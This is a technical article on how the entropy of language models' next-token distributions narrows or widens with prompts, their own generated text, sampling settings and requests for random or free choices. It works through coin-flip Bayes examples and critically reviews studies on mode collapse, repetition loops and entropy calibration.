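Bayes' rule needs a starting belief about the bias. The usual choice is a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act like a count of earlier heads and tails. After k heads in n flips,

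P(heads) = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

If a and b are both 1, every bias is equally plausible at the start. After eight heads in ten flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is 9/12 = 0.75, and the entropy of that flip falls from 0.693 to 0.562 nats. This fall of 0.131 nats is the warranted narrowing. A model that gave heads a probability of 0.95 would have an entropy of 0.199 nats, and the additional fall of 0.364 nats would count as collapse.

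The warranted amount depends on the starting belief as well as on the flips:

| Starting belief | Heads in ten flips | P(heads), before and after | Entropy in nats, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bias equally plausible (1, 1) | 5 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.693 to 0.693 |
| Any bias equally plausible (1, 1) | 8 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.693 to 0.562 |
| Any bias equally plausible (1, 1) | 10 | 0.50 to 0.92 | 0.693 to 0.287 |
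| Almost certainly fair (50, 50) | 8 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.693 to 0.692 |
| Probably favours heads (7, 3) | 2 | 0.70 to 0.45 | 0.611 to 0.688 |

In the last row, the evidence should widen the distribution. In the first row, the flips leave the next-flip distribution unchanged, but the standard deviation of the belief about the coin's bias falls from 0.29 to 0.14. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a next-flip probability gives only the average of this belief. An even split therefore can't show whether the model has strong evidence that the coin is fair or no evidence at all.

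Language models rarely start by giving each option equal probability. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested several small open models on 50 variations of phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and all the models favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to change this. Base models usually gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, regardless of the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models followed the stated bias somewhat better, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

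Listing actual flips worked better. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although even 100 didn't produce an exact match. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the error comes from their priors.

They also changed the coin's bias halfway through a list of 100 flips, from 75% heads to 25%. The models' predictions adjusted faster than the standard formula allows. A modified rule fitted better. It multiplies a and b by a discount γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new flip. This helps when the bias changes, but it also makes the order of the flips matter even if the bias is constant. With an illustrative γ of 0.9 and a uniform starting belief, the probability of heads is 0.69 after eight heads followed by two tails, and 0.84 after two tails followed by eight heads. The standard formula gives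 0.75 in both cases. The discount produces a recency bias like the one in GPT-3's film-review labels.

Samanta and colleagues found larger errors when they showed seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips one at a time and asked for a prediction after each. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Starting beliefs are unlikely to explain these errors, because they should matter little after many flips.

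The wording of the request might explain the larger models' results. Their prompt said "Predict the next flip" and offered heads and tails as options. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should choose heads every time once heads is more likely. A probability near 1 for heads is therefore an error if the task is to estimate how likely heads is, but reasonable if the task is to give a single best guess. The format also matters, because the smaller models could give visibly different predictions when all the flips appeared in one prompt.

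### From random-looking flips to a fixed pattern

The Beta formula doesn't depend on the order of the flips. If heads and tails alternate for ten flips, there are five of each, so by the formula the output distribution should not narrow. But most people would expect the alternation to continue.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on repeating sequences of coin flips, such as heads, tails, tails. The prompt said the flips might come from a fair coin or from a non-random algorithm. After a short sequence, the models continued with flips that looked random, although in related tests they produced fewer long runs than a real coin would. After more repetitions, the models switched sharply to continuing the pattern.

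The researchers measured this by adding the probabilities of all six-flip continuations that fit the pattern. For a three-flip pattern like this one, 3 of the 64 continuations fit, so a fair coin would give a total of 4.7%. In one GPT-3.5 model, the total rose to nearly 100%. In an older model, the total rose more gradually for longer patterns and stayed lower.

Bigelow and colleagues take the sharp change as a sign of model selection, in which the network follows whichever explanation of the data is currently most probable. Model averaging would instead weight every explanation by its probability, which they argue should produce a gradual change. A small calculation suggests that the two are harder to tell apart than this implies. Suppose the only explanations are a fair coin and one particular pattern, and the pattern starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each flip that fits the pattern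 doubles the odds in its favour.

| Flips that fit | Probability of the pattern | Next flip fits, by averaging | Next flip fits, by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |

Averaging also goes from near-even odds to near-certainty within eight flips, so a steep rise is only weak evidence for selection. The intermediate values would be more informative, because averaging passes through 0.75 while selection skips it. Under either account, a sudden fall in entropy can be warranted, because fourteen flips that fit a pattern are strong evidence for that pattern.

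### Anchors and sentence structure

A number in a prompt can also act as a hint. Suppose a user asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 1,500 km, and then asks for its length. The 1,500 km figure is called an anchor if it pulls the model's estimate towards 1,500 km. An anchor could move the estimates, bring them closer together, or do both. The table gives four invented sets of equally likely estimates.

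| Effect of the anchor | Estimates (km) | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 | 900 | 224 | 1.386 |
| Shift only | 1,200, 1,400, 1,600, 1,800 | 1,500 | 224 | 1.386 |
| Narrowing only | 800, 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.693 |
| Both | 1,400, 1,600 | 1,500 | 100 | 0.693 |

The average estimate alone can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, and entropy alone can't distinguish the first from the second. Entropy ignores the distance between numbers, so four estimates 1 km apart would have the same entropy as four estimates 200 km apart. The standard deviation captures that difference. The effect of suggesting an answer to a factual question should be measured with the same care. Researchers can also repeat a suggested answer many times to test how consistently a model still gives the correct one.

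Structural priming is a real example of a shift without narrowing. English speakers can say "gave the book to the man" (a prepositional dative) or "gave the man the book" (a double-object dative), and people who have just met one form are more likely to use it. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested seven base models by giving them a sentence in one form and then the beginning of an unrelated sentence to complete, such as "The student sent the".

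All seven models used each form more often after a matching sentence. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B and the entropy over the three categories, calculated from the published percentages.

| Preceding sentence | Prepositional | Double-object | Neither | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 3.2% | 86.4% | 0.47 |
| Prepositional | 30.8% | 4.0% | 65.2% | 0.77 |
| Double-object | 19.6% | 10.1% | 70.3% | 0.80 |

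The example sentence roughly tripled the frequency of the matching form, but it also widened the distribution over structures. Without an example, most completions used neither form, and the example moved some of that probability to less common structures. If priming were much stronger, it would narrow the distribution, because most completions would use the primed form.

Some of the change comes from seeing any dative sentence, since even a double-object example nearly doubled the share of prepositional completions, from 10.4% to 19.6%. The further rise to 30.8% after a prepositional example is better evidence that the specific structure matters. Priming was usually stronger when the new sentence reused a noun from the example. For Qwen3-8B, double-object completions after a matching example rose from 10.1% to 28.2%. Primed completions also shared more words with the example, so wording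 might narrow even while the mix of structures widens.

An automatic classifier produced these percentages, and it was only moderately reliable on the rarer structures. The researchers also labelled 2,700 completions by hand from three models other than Qwen. In that set, the matching form was still more common with an unrelated example than with no example, but only one of the six increases was statistically reliable. Each comparison used only 100 completions per condition, so the hand-labelled results are weaker evidence than the larger set, though they don't contradict it.

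### When more context widens the distribution

More context lowers entropy on average, but a particular piece of context can raise it. Yang and colleagues varied the amount of information in their prompts and found no consistent effect on the branching factor. Longer excerpts from news articles generally lowered it. On Cognac, a task that asks for text on a topic that avoids certain words, forbidding more words could raise it.

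Yang and colleagues suggest that negated instructions are difficult to process. A simpler explanation is that a prohibition can remove the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name a tree gives "oak" a probability of 0.90 and ten other trees 0.01 each. Its entropy is 0.555 nats. If the prompt forbids "oak" and the model obeys, each of the other ten has a probability of 0.10 and the entropy rises to 2.303 nats. With truncation at 0.9, as in their experiments, the rise would be larger, from 0 to 2.197 nats. This widening is appropriate because the user has ruled out the model's usual choice.

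A prohibition doesn't always have this effect. In the earlier example with four trees, removing "oak" lowers the entropy from 0.95 to 0.83 nats, because "maple" then dominates the remaining options. A prohibition also mentions the word it forbids, which might make that word more likely. To tell these effects apart, a researcher could record the total probability of the forbidden words and the entropy of the distribution over the remaining words.

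An unexpected message can widen a distribution too. In another test by Yang and colleagues, the prompt described a task, the current situation and a partial plan, followed by a message from the environment. For example, a warehouse robot might be about to carry a fragile package through corridor B. One version of the message said that everything was going to plan, another said that a cart was blocking the corridor, and a third contained random characters. Both the blocked-corridor message and the random characters raised the branching factor of the model's next words compared with the expected message. The effect was smaller, and occasionally close to zero, in the most heavily post-trained models.

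Some widening is appropriate when a corridor is blocked, because the robot has good reason to consider several new actions. But random characters also widened the distribution, even though they gave the robot no new options. A rise in the branching factor therefore can't show that a model has reconsidered its plan. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the additional continuations contain different workable actions or just different wording.

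## The model's own preceding text

A long reply soon makes up most of its own context, so each token the model samples can affect the spread of the next-token distribution at every later position.

A likely token usually makes the next distribution narrower, and an unlikely one usually makes it wider. If a story continues as the model predicted, the model's other predictions about it probably still hold. A strange word could have several explanations, each suggesting a different continuation.

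Entropy doesn't necessarily fall as a reply gets longer. More context lowers entropy on average, but only for predictions of the same token, and token 51 could be harder to predict than token 50. Researchers therefore have to measure the trend.

### The decline over a reply

Yang and colleagues computed the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token, in five-token blocks of replies from Llama-3-70B and its instruction-tuned version. In most tasks, it fell fairly smoothly as the reply got longer. The base model started much higher, at about 12 in some replies, compared with about 1.2 for the tuned model. Adding information to the prompt, such as a longer story plot, mainly changed where the branching factor started and how fast it fell. Within a task, it ended at about the same level regardless of how much information the prompt gave.

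The branching factor also fell when the prompt was a string of random tokens. Such a prompt has no subject or task, so the decline can't depend on the model gradually inferring what the user wants.

Part of the decline in base models might come from a minority of samples that fall into repetition loops. Suppose every sample starts at 2 nats per token, and half later fall into loops with almost no entropy. The average drops to about 1 nat and the branching factor drops from 7.4 to about 2.7, although the other half haven't narrowed. Base models are prone to such loops, and the published curves are averages. A separate curve for the samples that don't repeat themselves would show how much of the decline comes from loops.

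### Replacing the model's own words

To find out what causes the decline, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the reply with the same number of random tokens, then let the model continue. They compared the result with an ordinary reply at the same positions. In three pairs of base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped after the replacement and then generally fell again. It stayed lower in the post-trained models and fell back faster. One post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a branching factor of only 1.1 to 1.4, and the researchers caution that noise could account for much of its curve's shape.

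Base models show the same pattern, so post-training can't be the only cause of the decline. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to self-conditioning, meaning that the model narrows its distribution as it conditions on its own words. The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation, because the random tokens both come from another source and make no sense. Once the model has written a few sentences after them, the recent context is coherent again, and coherent text might be easier to continue no matter who wrote it. Replacing the opening with a sensible passage by a person or another model would separate the two explanations.

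The test with messages from the environment, described in the previous section, has a similar limit. It covered a chess endgame, a debugging job, a search drone and the warehouse robot, but Yang and colleagues measured only the continuation right after each message, so the test doesn't show how long the widening lasts.

### Long reasoning and late changes of course

If the distribution narrows as a reply grows, a model that reasons at length will reach its final answer late, when the distribution is already narrow. Yang and colleagues argue that this is why step-by-step reasoning gives more consistent answers. It can't be the whole reason, because in their comparison at matched lengths, mentioned earlier, the two reasoning models had narrower distributions even at the earliest positions. These models, Llama models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, had not yet written any long reasoning at that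 point.

Yang and colleagues also measured consistency directly on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across repeated samples, for single answers and for the majority vote of 16 answers.

| Model | Branching factor | Single answer | Majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, reasoning | 1.23 | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| 70B, instruction-tuned | 1.28 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
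| 70B, base | 1.31 | 27.8 | 9.2 |
| 8B, reasoning | 1.23 | 27.1 | 9.1 |
| 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.31 | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| 8B, base | 1.35 | 36.4 | 14.1 |

Among models of the same size, those with lower branching factors were more consistent. This relationship does not hold across sizes, since the two reasoning models have the same branching factor but the smaller one varies almost twice as much. Accuracy probably explains some of this, because a model that is nearly always right will give mostly the same answers, however many ways it can phrase the reasoning.

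In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of answers from the 8B reasoning model and sampled new endings. They report that accuracy fell substantially at both positions, and sharply at token 200, and conclude that late changes of course are prone to error. They recommend branching early to get several different answers.

This procedure shouldn't reduce accuracy. If a model writes 200 tokens and then resamples the rest from the same distribution, the result is another ordinary answer, which should be as accurate on average as the original, wherever the cut is made. Starting only from correct answers would produce a loss, but the loss would be smaller at token 200 than at an earlier cut because more of each correct answer would remain. The reported loss therefore probably comes from some other difference between the runs, such as the sampling settings, a length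 limit or the way the software returned the partial answer to the model. Branching early may still be good advice because more choices are open then.

A better test of a late change is to force a different token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, now an old model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They generated one answer to each question. At each position in that answer, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each.

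In one question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely final answer until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on it almost always answered Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. The model's estimated confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. The distribution was narrow at the end because the model had already chosen "Mia", and it didn't show that the choice had been close.

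Some of these forks occurred at words with no obvious importance. In a problem about electricity costs, the most likely answer changed from $3,528 to $504 when the model wrote "by" instead of an opening bracket. Using about 30 questions per task, the researchers detected at least one abrupt change in 43% of MMLU questions and 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names, but in none of the questions about tracking a coin.

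Those percentages may be too high. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability, which counts probability twice because likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample. A few of the 30 continuations can then dominate, making the estimates noisier. The change at "Mia" is more convincing because it persisted through the rest of the answer, and each position had its own samples.

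### Own text and other models' text

Replacing a model's words with another model's answer to the same question is a less extreme intervention than replacing them with nonsense. G. and Lindsey did this with five instruction-tuned models from different families, with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 20 questions. They then placed every answer in the assistant's turn of every model and measured next-token entropy along the text.

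All five models had lower entropy on their own answers than on any other model's. If each source were equally likely to give the lowest entropy, this would happen once in 3,125 tries. One model writing more predictable text than the others would not explain the result, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

The advantage grew with model size, from roughly zero at around 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats per token at around 70 billion. Each size class had only two or three models, and the comparison answers always came from the same five large models. A small model's own answers therefore differed from the comparison answers in quality as well as authorship. If the large models' answers were tidier and easier to follow, that could have hidden an advantage in the small models. Comparing small models with one another would avoid this problem.

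G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit self-recognition, but the lower entropy could have a simpler cause than the model identifying the author. A model's own text consists of tokens it gave a reasonable probability, while another model's text contains more low-probability tokens. If those tokens raise entropy, the model would have lower entropy on its own text even without recognizing it.

### How surprise changes entropy

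G. and Lindsey tested the effect of unexpected tokens by fixing a context and changing only the next token. In one example, the most likely token was "were", and less likely ones included "lived" and "built". They appended one candidate at a time, covering 20 ranks from the most likely to the least, and recorded the entropy at the following position. The results roughly fit a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

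- H is the entropy before the token appears.
- S is the token's surprise, −ln p.
- ΔH is the entropy at the next position minus H.
- (S − H)/H is the relative excess surprise. It is positive if the token was more surprising than the model should expect on average, and negative if it was less.
- a measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise.
- β is the relative change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

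They fitted the line to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at the start of chat replies, to the same model on web text without a template, and to the base model on web text. The value of a was similar in all three cases. β was near zero on web text for both models but strongly negative under the chat template.

In the following example, which uses invented values, a is 0.2, β is 0 for web text and −0.3 for chat, and the starting entropy is 1 nat.

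| Probability of the token | S (nats) | (S − H)/H | Next entropy, web text | Next entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | −0.64 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 0.37 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 |

In the chat column, entropy falls even after a token of average surprise, and only a fairly unlikely token raises it.

G. and Lindsey don't identify what makes β negative. Post-training is clearly involved, since it teaches the model to write predictable replies within the template, and without the template the tuned model had a β near zero, like the base model. Where the measurements were taken may explain much of the rest. All the chat measurements came from the start of the reply, one of the few places where a chat model has several real options. Most later positions have almost none, which is why the model's median entropy on its own chat text is close to zero.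 A high-entropy position in a chat reply will therefore usually precede a lower one, whichever token the model picks. On web text the median is far higher, so entropy doesn't tend to fall towards zero in the same way. Measuring in the middle of replies, at positions with the same starting entropy as the web text, would test this explanation.

The model's internal activity provides some evidence that surprise is a cause: artificially strengthening the model's representation of surprise raises its entropy.

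The rule is also relevant to self-recognition. When a model continues its own text at temperature 1, the average surprise of its tokens equals H, by the definition of entropy, so the first term averages zero. Another author's text usually has an average surprise above H, which makes the first term positive and raises entropy. This difference would give the model's own text an advantage even if the model could not recognise it.

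G. and Lindsey also suggest a cascade, in which post-training makes the model more confident, its tokens become less surprising, and the low surprise narrows the distribution further. By their own rule, the surprise term can't cause this further narrowing at temperature 1. A confident model's tokens have low surprise S on average, but its entropy H is equally low, so S − H still averages zero. For entropy to keep falling, either β must be negative or the sampling method must pick likely tokens more often than the model's probabilities specify.

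### Why entropy rises in one study and falls in another

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that entropy per token rises as base models generate, which seems to contradict the falling branching factor.

A language model is entropy calibrated if its entropy on text it generates equals its log loss on human-written text, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to each token. If its entropy is higher than its log loss, the text it generates is less predictable to it than human text is, and tends to become incoherent. If its entropy is lower, the model tends to repeat itself.

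Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program, and the model generated a continuation of up to 1,024 tokens. For stories and programs, the prompt also included the original request. They averaged results over 5,000 examples per dataset. Log loss on the human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. Entropy on the generated text started close to that log loss and rose steadily above it.

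They attribute this to rare tokens. Training requires a model to give some probability to a huge number of rare words and phrases. Occasionally the model samples one and has to continue from a context it has hardly ever seen. Its predictions are then less certain, which makes another odd token more likely, and the errors accumulate.

They illustrate this with a simplified model that derails whenever it emits a token it saw only once in training. The chance of emitting such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens and α describes how quickly frequency drops from common words to rare ones. In their programs, α was about 1.5, so eight times as much data would halve the chance. In their stories, α was about 1.11, so halving it would take roughly 900 times as much. The real models followed a similar pattern, with larger models drifting less than smaller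 ones on code but almost as much on stories and Wikipedia text.

The table compares this study with the two that seem to conflict with it.

| Study | Sampling of base models | Starting text | Trend in entropy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Temperature 1, full distribution | 128 tokens of human text | Rises | Log loss on human text |
| G. and Lindsey | Several temperatures | Web text | About flat at temperature 1, falls at lower temperatures | Earlier positions |
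| Yang and colleagues | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Tasks, news, story plots or random tokens | Falls | Earlier positions |

The sampling method can change the direction of the trend. Under the surprise rule, the trend depends on how surprising the sampled tokens are compared with H, the entropy of the model's full distribution at temperature 1. Temperatures below 1 and truncation both favor likelier tokens, so the average surprise is below H and entropy drifts down. The earlier "Name a tree" distribution, with an entropy of 0.95 nats, shows the size of the effect. The last column again uses an invented value of 0.2 for a, with β set to zero.

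| Sampling setting | Average surprise of the sampled token (nats) | Relative excess surprise | Expected change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.86 | −0.09 | −1.7% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.37 | −7.4% |
| Temperature 2 | 1.36 | 0.43 | +8.6% |

If entropy kept falling by 1.7% per token, it would halve in about 40 tokens. Real distributions change shape from one position to the next, so the calculation shows only the direction in which entropy drifts. That direction matches what G. and Lindsey found when they generated text with the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. Entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one.

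Truncation affects Yang and colleagues' results by preventing the model from sampling the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rise, and by excluding those tokens from the measured entropy. A researcher could separate these effects by sampling with truncation but computing entropy from the full distribution.

How much the distribution narrows during generation also depends on the starting text. The first 128 tokens of a story give a base model the genre, characters and style. A bare task or a random string leaves the kind of text open, and the distribution can narrow a great deal as the model's first tokens establish it. This process probably explains some of the early fall in the branching factor, and Cao and colleagues' design largely excludes it.

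A small disagreement remains at temperature 1, where one trend is flat and the other rises. G. and Lindsey used only 20 continuations per temperature, so they could easily have missed a slow rise. Their rule also describes a single step, so it wouldn't capture the lasting damage from a rare token.

A distribution can narrow during a reply and still be too wide, as it would if entropy fell from 3.0 to 2.8 nats while log loss stayed at 2.5. Measured against log loss, the narrowing that truncation causes can be a correction. But in Cao and colleagues' tests, lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced entropy and raised log loss, so the models gave less probability to what people had written. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with entropy below their log loss. The researchers prove that adjusting each token's probability according to how much entropy would follow it could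 in theory correct the entropy without raising log loss, but the procedure is far too slow to use.

### Repetition loops

If narrowing keeps reinforcing itself, the model can end up repeating the same words indefinitely. Each repetition is further evidence that the text is repetitive, much as each matching flip in the previous section was further evidence for the fixed pattern of heads and tails. The next copy therefore becomes more likely, and entropy approaches zero at every position in the repeated text.

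Chance alone would rarely produce such loops. *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy* (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses Kac's lemma, which gives the average time a random process takes to return to the same sequence. For a typical sequence of n tokens with entropy H per token, the wait is about exp(nH) tokens. At 2 nats per token, a ten-token phrase would recur about once in 485 million tokens. At 0.8 nats the wait is about 3,000 tokens, and at 0.1 nats it is about three.

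The lemma assumes that the process follows the same statistical rules throughout. This assumption fails for a language model because a phrase becomes more likely once it is in the context, so real loops can start much sooner than the formula predicts.

*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-4B-Base, sampled at temperature 0.5, was given a 1,000-token text. The model generated about 50 tokens and then repeated one sentence about art over and over.

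They describe such loops as geometric collapse. The next-token distribution at each step is a point in a space with one dimension per vocabulary token, and a generated text traces a path through that space. In normal writing the path keeps reaching new regions. In a loop it returns to the same few points. They measure this with the correlation dimension, d. If C(ε) is the share of pairs of points on the path that are closer together than a distance ε, then

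C(ε) ∝ ε^d

for small ε. A path confined to a simple closed curve has a dimension of about 1, and one that spreads out in many directions has a higher value. Du and Tanaka-Ishii count a text as collapsed if its dimension falls to 8 or below within 1,000 generated tokens.

Their most informative experiment adjusts the temperature at every step to hold next-token entropy at a fixed value. Texts still collapsed when that value was low, which suggests that falling entropy is not the only cause of loops. At 2 nats, or more than seven effective choices per token, exact loops were less common, but the dimension still fell, and the model reused sentence templates or restated the same point in different words.

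Collapse can also be reduced without raising entropy. Du and Tanaka-Ishii developed a method that weakens the most persistent patterns in the model's stored record of earlier tokens, without directly changing the token probabilities. The share of texts that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56% at temperature 0.7, and from 5% to 33% with entropy fixed at 1 nat. Weakening randomly chosen patterns by the same amount worked less well, which suggests that the persistent patterns contribute to the loops.

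The researchers say that their method allows stable generation at entropies as low as 0.8 nats per token, whereas standard sampling typically collapses near 2.0. The 0.8 figure is optimistic, since two-thirds of the texts still collapsed at 1 nat. The main results also come from one small base model continuing one philosophy article, and the entropies were calculated over only the 50 most likely tokens.

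The 2.0 figure can't be a general limit, because chat models routinely write at much lower entropies without looping. Nearly all the tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's own chat text had an entropy below 1 nat. The difference may be that a chat model's distribution is already narrow at temperature 1, where the average surprisal of sampled tokens matches the distribution's entropy. A base model reaches the same entropy only at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the average surprisal at every step smaller than the entropy at temperature 1, which keeps narrowing the distribution.

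## Requests for a random or free choice

A one-word reply is simpler to study than the long texts in the previous section because it has almost no earlier words of its own to narrow the distribution. The usual explanation for a narrow distribution, that one answer is correct, also doesn't apply to requests such as "Roll a die" or "Name a tree". In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and it mostly answered Valparaíso, Chile.

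### What counts as the right distribution

For a fair die, the request fixes the target, so anything narrower than an even split among the six faces is collapse.

"Name a tree" doesn't require every tree to be equally likely, and people favour some trees too. A model's free choices should therefore be compared with something other than a uniform distribution, such as people's answers to the same request.

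The word "random" can also be ambiguous. People asked to pick a random number might say the first one that comes to mind, and a model that predicts human text well should then reproduce their bias toward certain numbers. Naming a mechanism in the request, such as a fair die, avoids this ambiguity.

*B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) kept the possible answers fixed and changed only the kind of question. Its questions about digits were "Which digit is the only even prime number?", "What is the 50th decimal digit of pi?", "Which digit between 0 and 9 do you prefer?" and "Generate a random digit between 0 and 9." Zero entropy is right for the first question, where the model should always answer 2, but wrong for the last, where its answers should be random. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time.

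Some of that 70% comes from the sampling temperature, which was 0.7. At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o still chose 7 about 40% of the time. If the other nine digits are roughly equally likely, the softmax formula gives a rate between 48% and 62% at temperature 1, far above the 10% expected from a uniform choice.

### The dispute over "97"

According to *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a writer called Janus gave the earliest account of mode collapse in models trained on human feedback, in 2022. At the time, OpenAI offered a base model, davinci, and a newer model that followed instructions, text-davinci-002. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on other numbers.

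The model's most likely number depended on the prompt's wording, but it was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between 10% and 70%. Janus also tried prompts about a fair die, in case the model was imitating people's poor sense of randomness, and the model gave the highest probability to the highest number. But when the prompt looked like a Python session, the distribution became flatter than davinci's.

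Janus blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had published little about how it trained text-davinci-002, and people who knew more later told Janus that the model had not gone through RLHF. It had apparently learned from highly rated sample answers instead.

A reply in 2023 added text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF and did not concentrate its probability on 97. In the reply's tests on four prompts, entropy did not differ consistently between the base model, davinci, and the other two models. On a further prompt, davinci had the lowest entropy of the three. Commenters then pointed out that davinci was the wrong comparison, because OpenAI had built both later models on another base model, code-davinci-002. With code-davinci-002 as the comparison, the case of a very narrow base distribution disappeared, but entropy still showed no consistent pattern.

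The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because two of the reply's four prompts apparently imitated a computer session, the format in which Janus had already found a flat distribution. A model's answers can vary little in conversation but widely in code, and averaging over both formats hides the difference.

Both sides drew conclusions about a training method from models whose history they had to guess. Olmo 3's published checkpoints now remove the need to guess, but testing several prompts still matters, because a model's most likely answer can change from 97 to 33 when the request is reworded. The choice of measure also matters. OpenAI's interface showed only the top few tokens, so the entropies reported in the reply had wide error ranges. One commenter also noted that a model could have ordinary entropy at every token even if all its stories ended at a wedding.

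### The One-Word Census

Parikh's census avoids most of these measurement problems by counting words. The October 2026 edition gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each at a requested temperature of 1. Earlier editions had 44 models, 31 prompts and four runs.

Across all models, 95% of the trees chosen were oaks, 95% of the tools were hammers and 92% of the flowers were roses. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. Virtues were the most varied, with honesty at 23%. When the prompt was only "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

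The one-word limit doesn't cause this. By the method Parikh used for this comparison, oak's share was 94% with the limit and 95% without it. The limit did affect names, since the most common answer for painters was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

Word frequency alone does not explain the models' choices. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in general frequency among the 122 words they picked. If they had chosen among the same answers in proportion to frequency, the top answer's average share would have been 12% instead of 63%. Like Valparaíso, "serendipity" seems to be a typical answer to a request for something arbitrary.

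### Agreement between models and narrowness within one

A pooled share of 46% could mean that nearly half the models always say "serendipity", or that every model says it nearly half the time. Someone who keeps asking one model would get no variety in the first case and a good deal in the second. The pooled share is the same in both cases, as with the two wordings of a yes-or-no question in the section on measuring spread.

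The 95% figure is less ambiguous. Most models must output "oak" nearly every time, so their individual distributions are narrow and favor the same answer.

Parikh measures the two separately. Self-distinctness is the number of different answers a model gives divided by the number of runs. Surprisal is the average −log₂ of an answer's share among all the other models' answers, with a small adjustment so that a unique answer doesn't get an infinite score. The table shows self-distinctness as the average number of different answers in eight runs.

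| Model | Different answers in eight runs | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.6 | 1.76 |
| WizardLM-2 | 4.0 | 3.04 |
| Phi-4 | 5.0 | 5.30 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gives a narrow range of conventional answers. Claude Fable 5's range is almost as narrow, but some of its common answers differ from those of other models, such as gouda for cheese and mango for fruit, which it gave in all eight runs. WizardLM-2's unusual answers come from sampling less likely options, while its most likely answers are the same as other models'. When Parikh set the temperature to 0, its surprisal fell to 0.94 bits, the lowest of any model. Phi-4's answers were still the most unusual at that temperature, with a surprisal of 3.32 bits.

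The same check doesn't work for every model, because the temperature setting had no effect on 47 of the 105 services, including those for all the Claude models and for GPT-5 and its successors. The spread of their answers reflects whatever settings the provider uses. The default reasoning setting also matters. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal was 2.10 bits without it and 1.54 bits with it. A reasoning model writes a lot of text before its one visible word, so the narrowing that occurs during a reply may affect even these short answers.

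Parikh compared the agreement between models with the agreement between people, using a set of American category norms from around 2004. Undergraduates had listed members of categories such as trees, and the comparison used what each person wrote first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of model answers and 36% of students' answers. For trees, it made up 95% and 31%. The clearest exception was countries, where most of the students named their own.

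Each person answered only once, so the norms can't show whether one person asked eight times would give more varied answers than one model. Counting one vote per model makes the comparison fairer. In the 14 categories where this was possible, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's.

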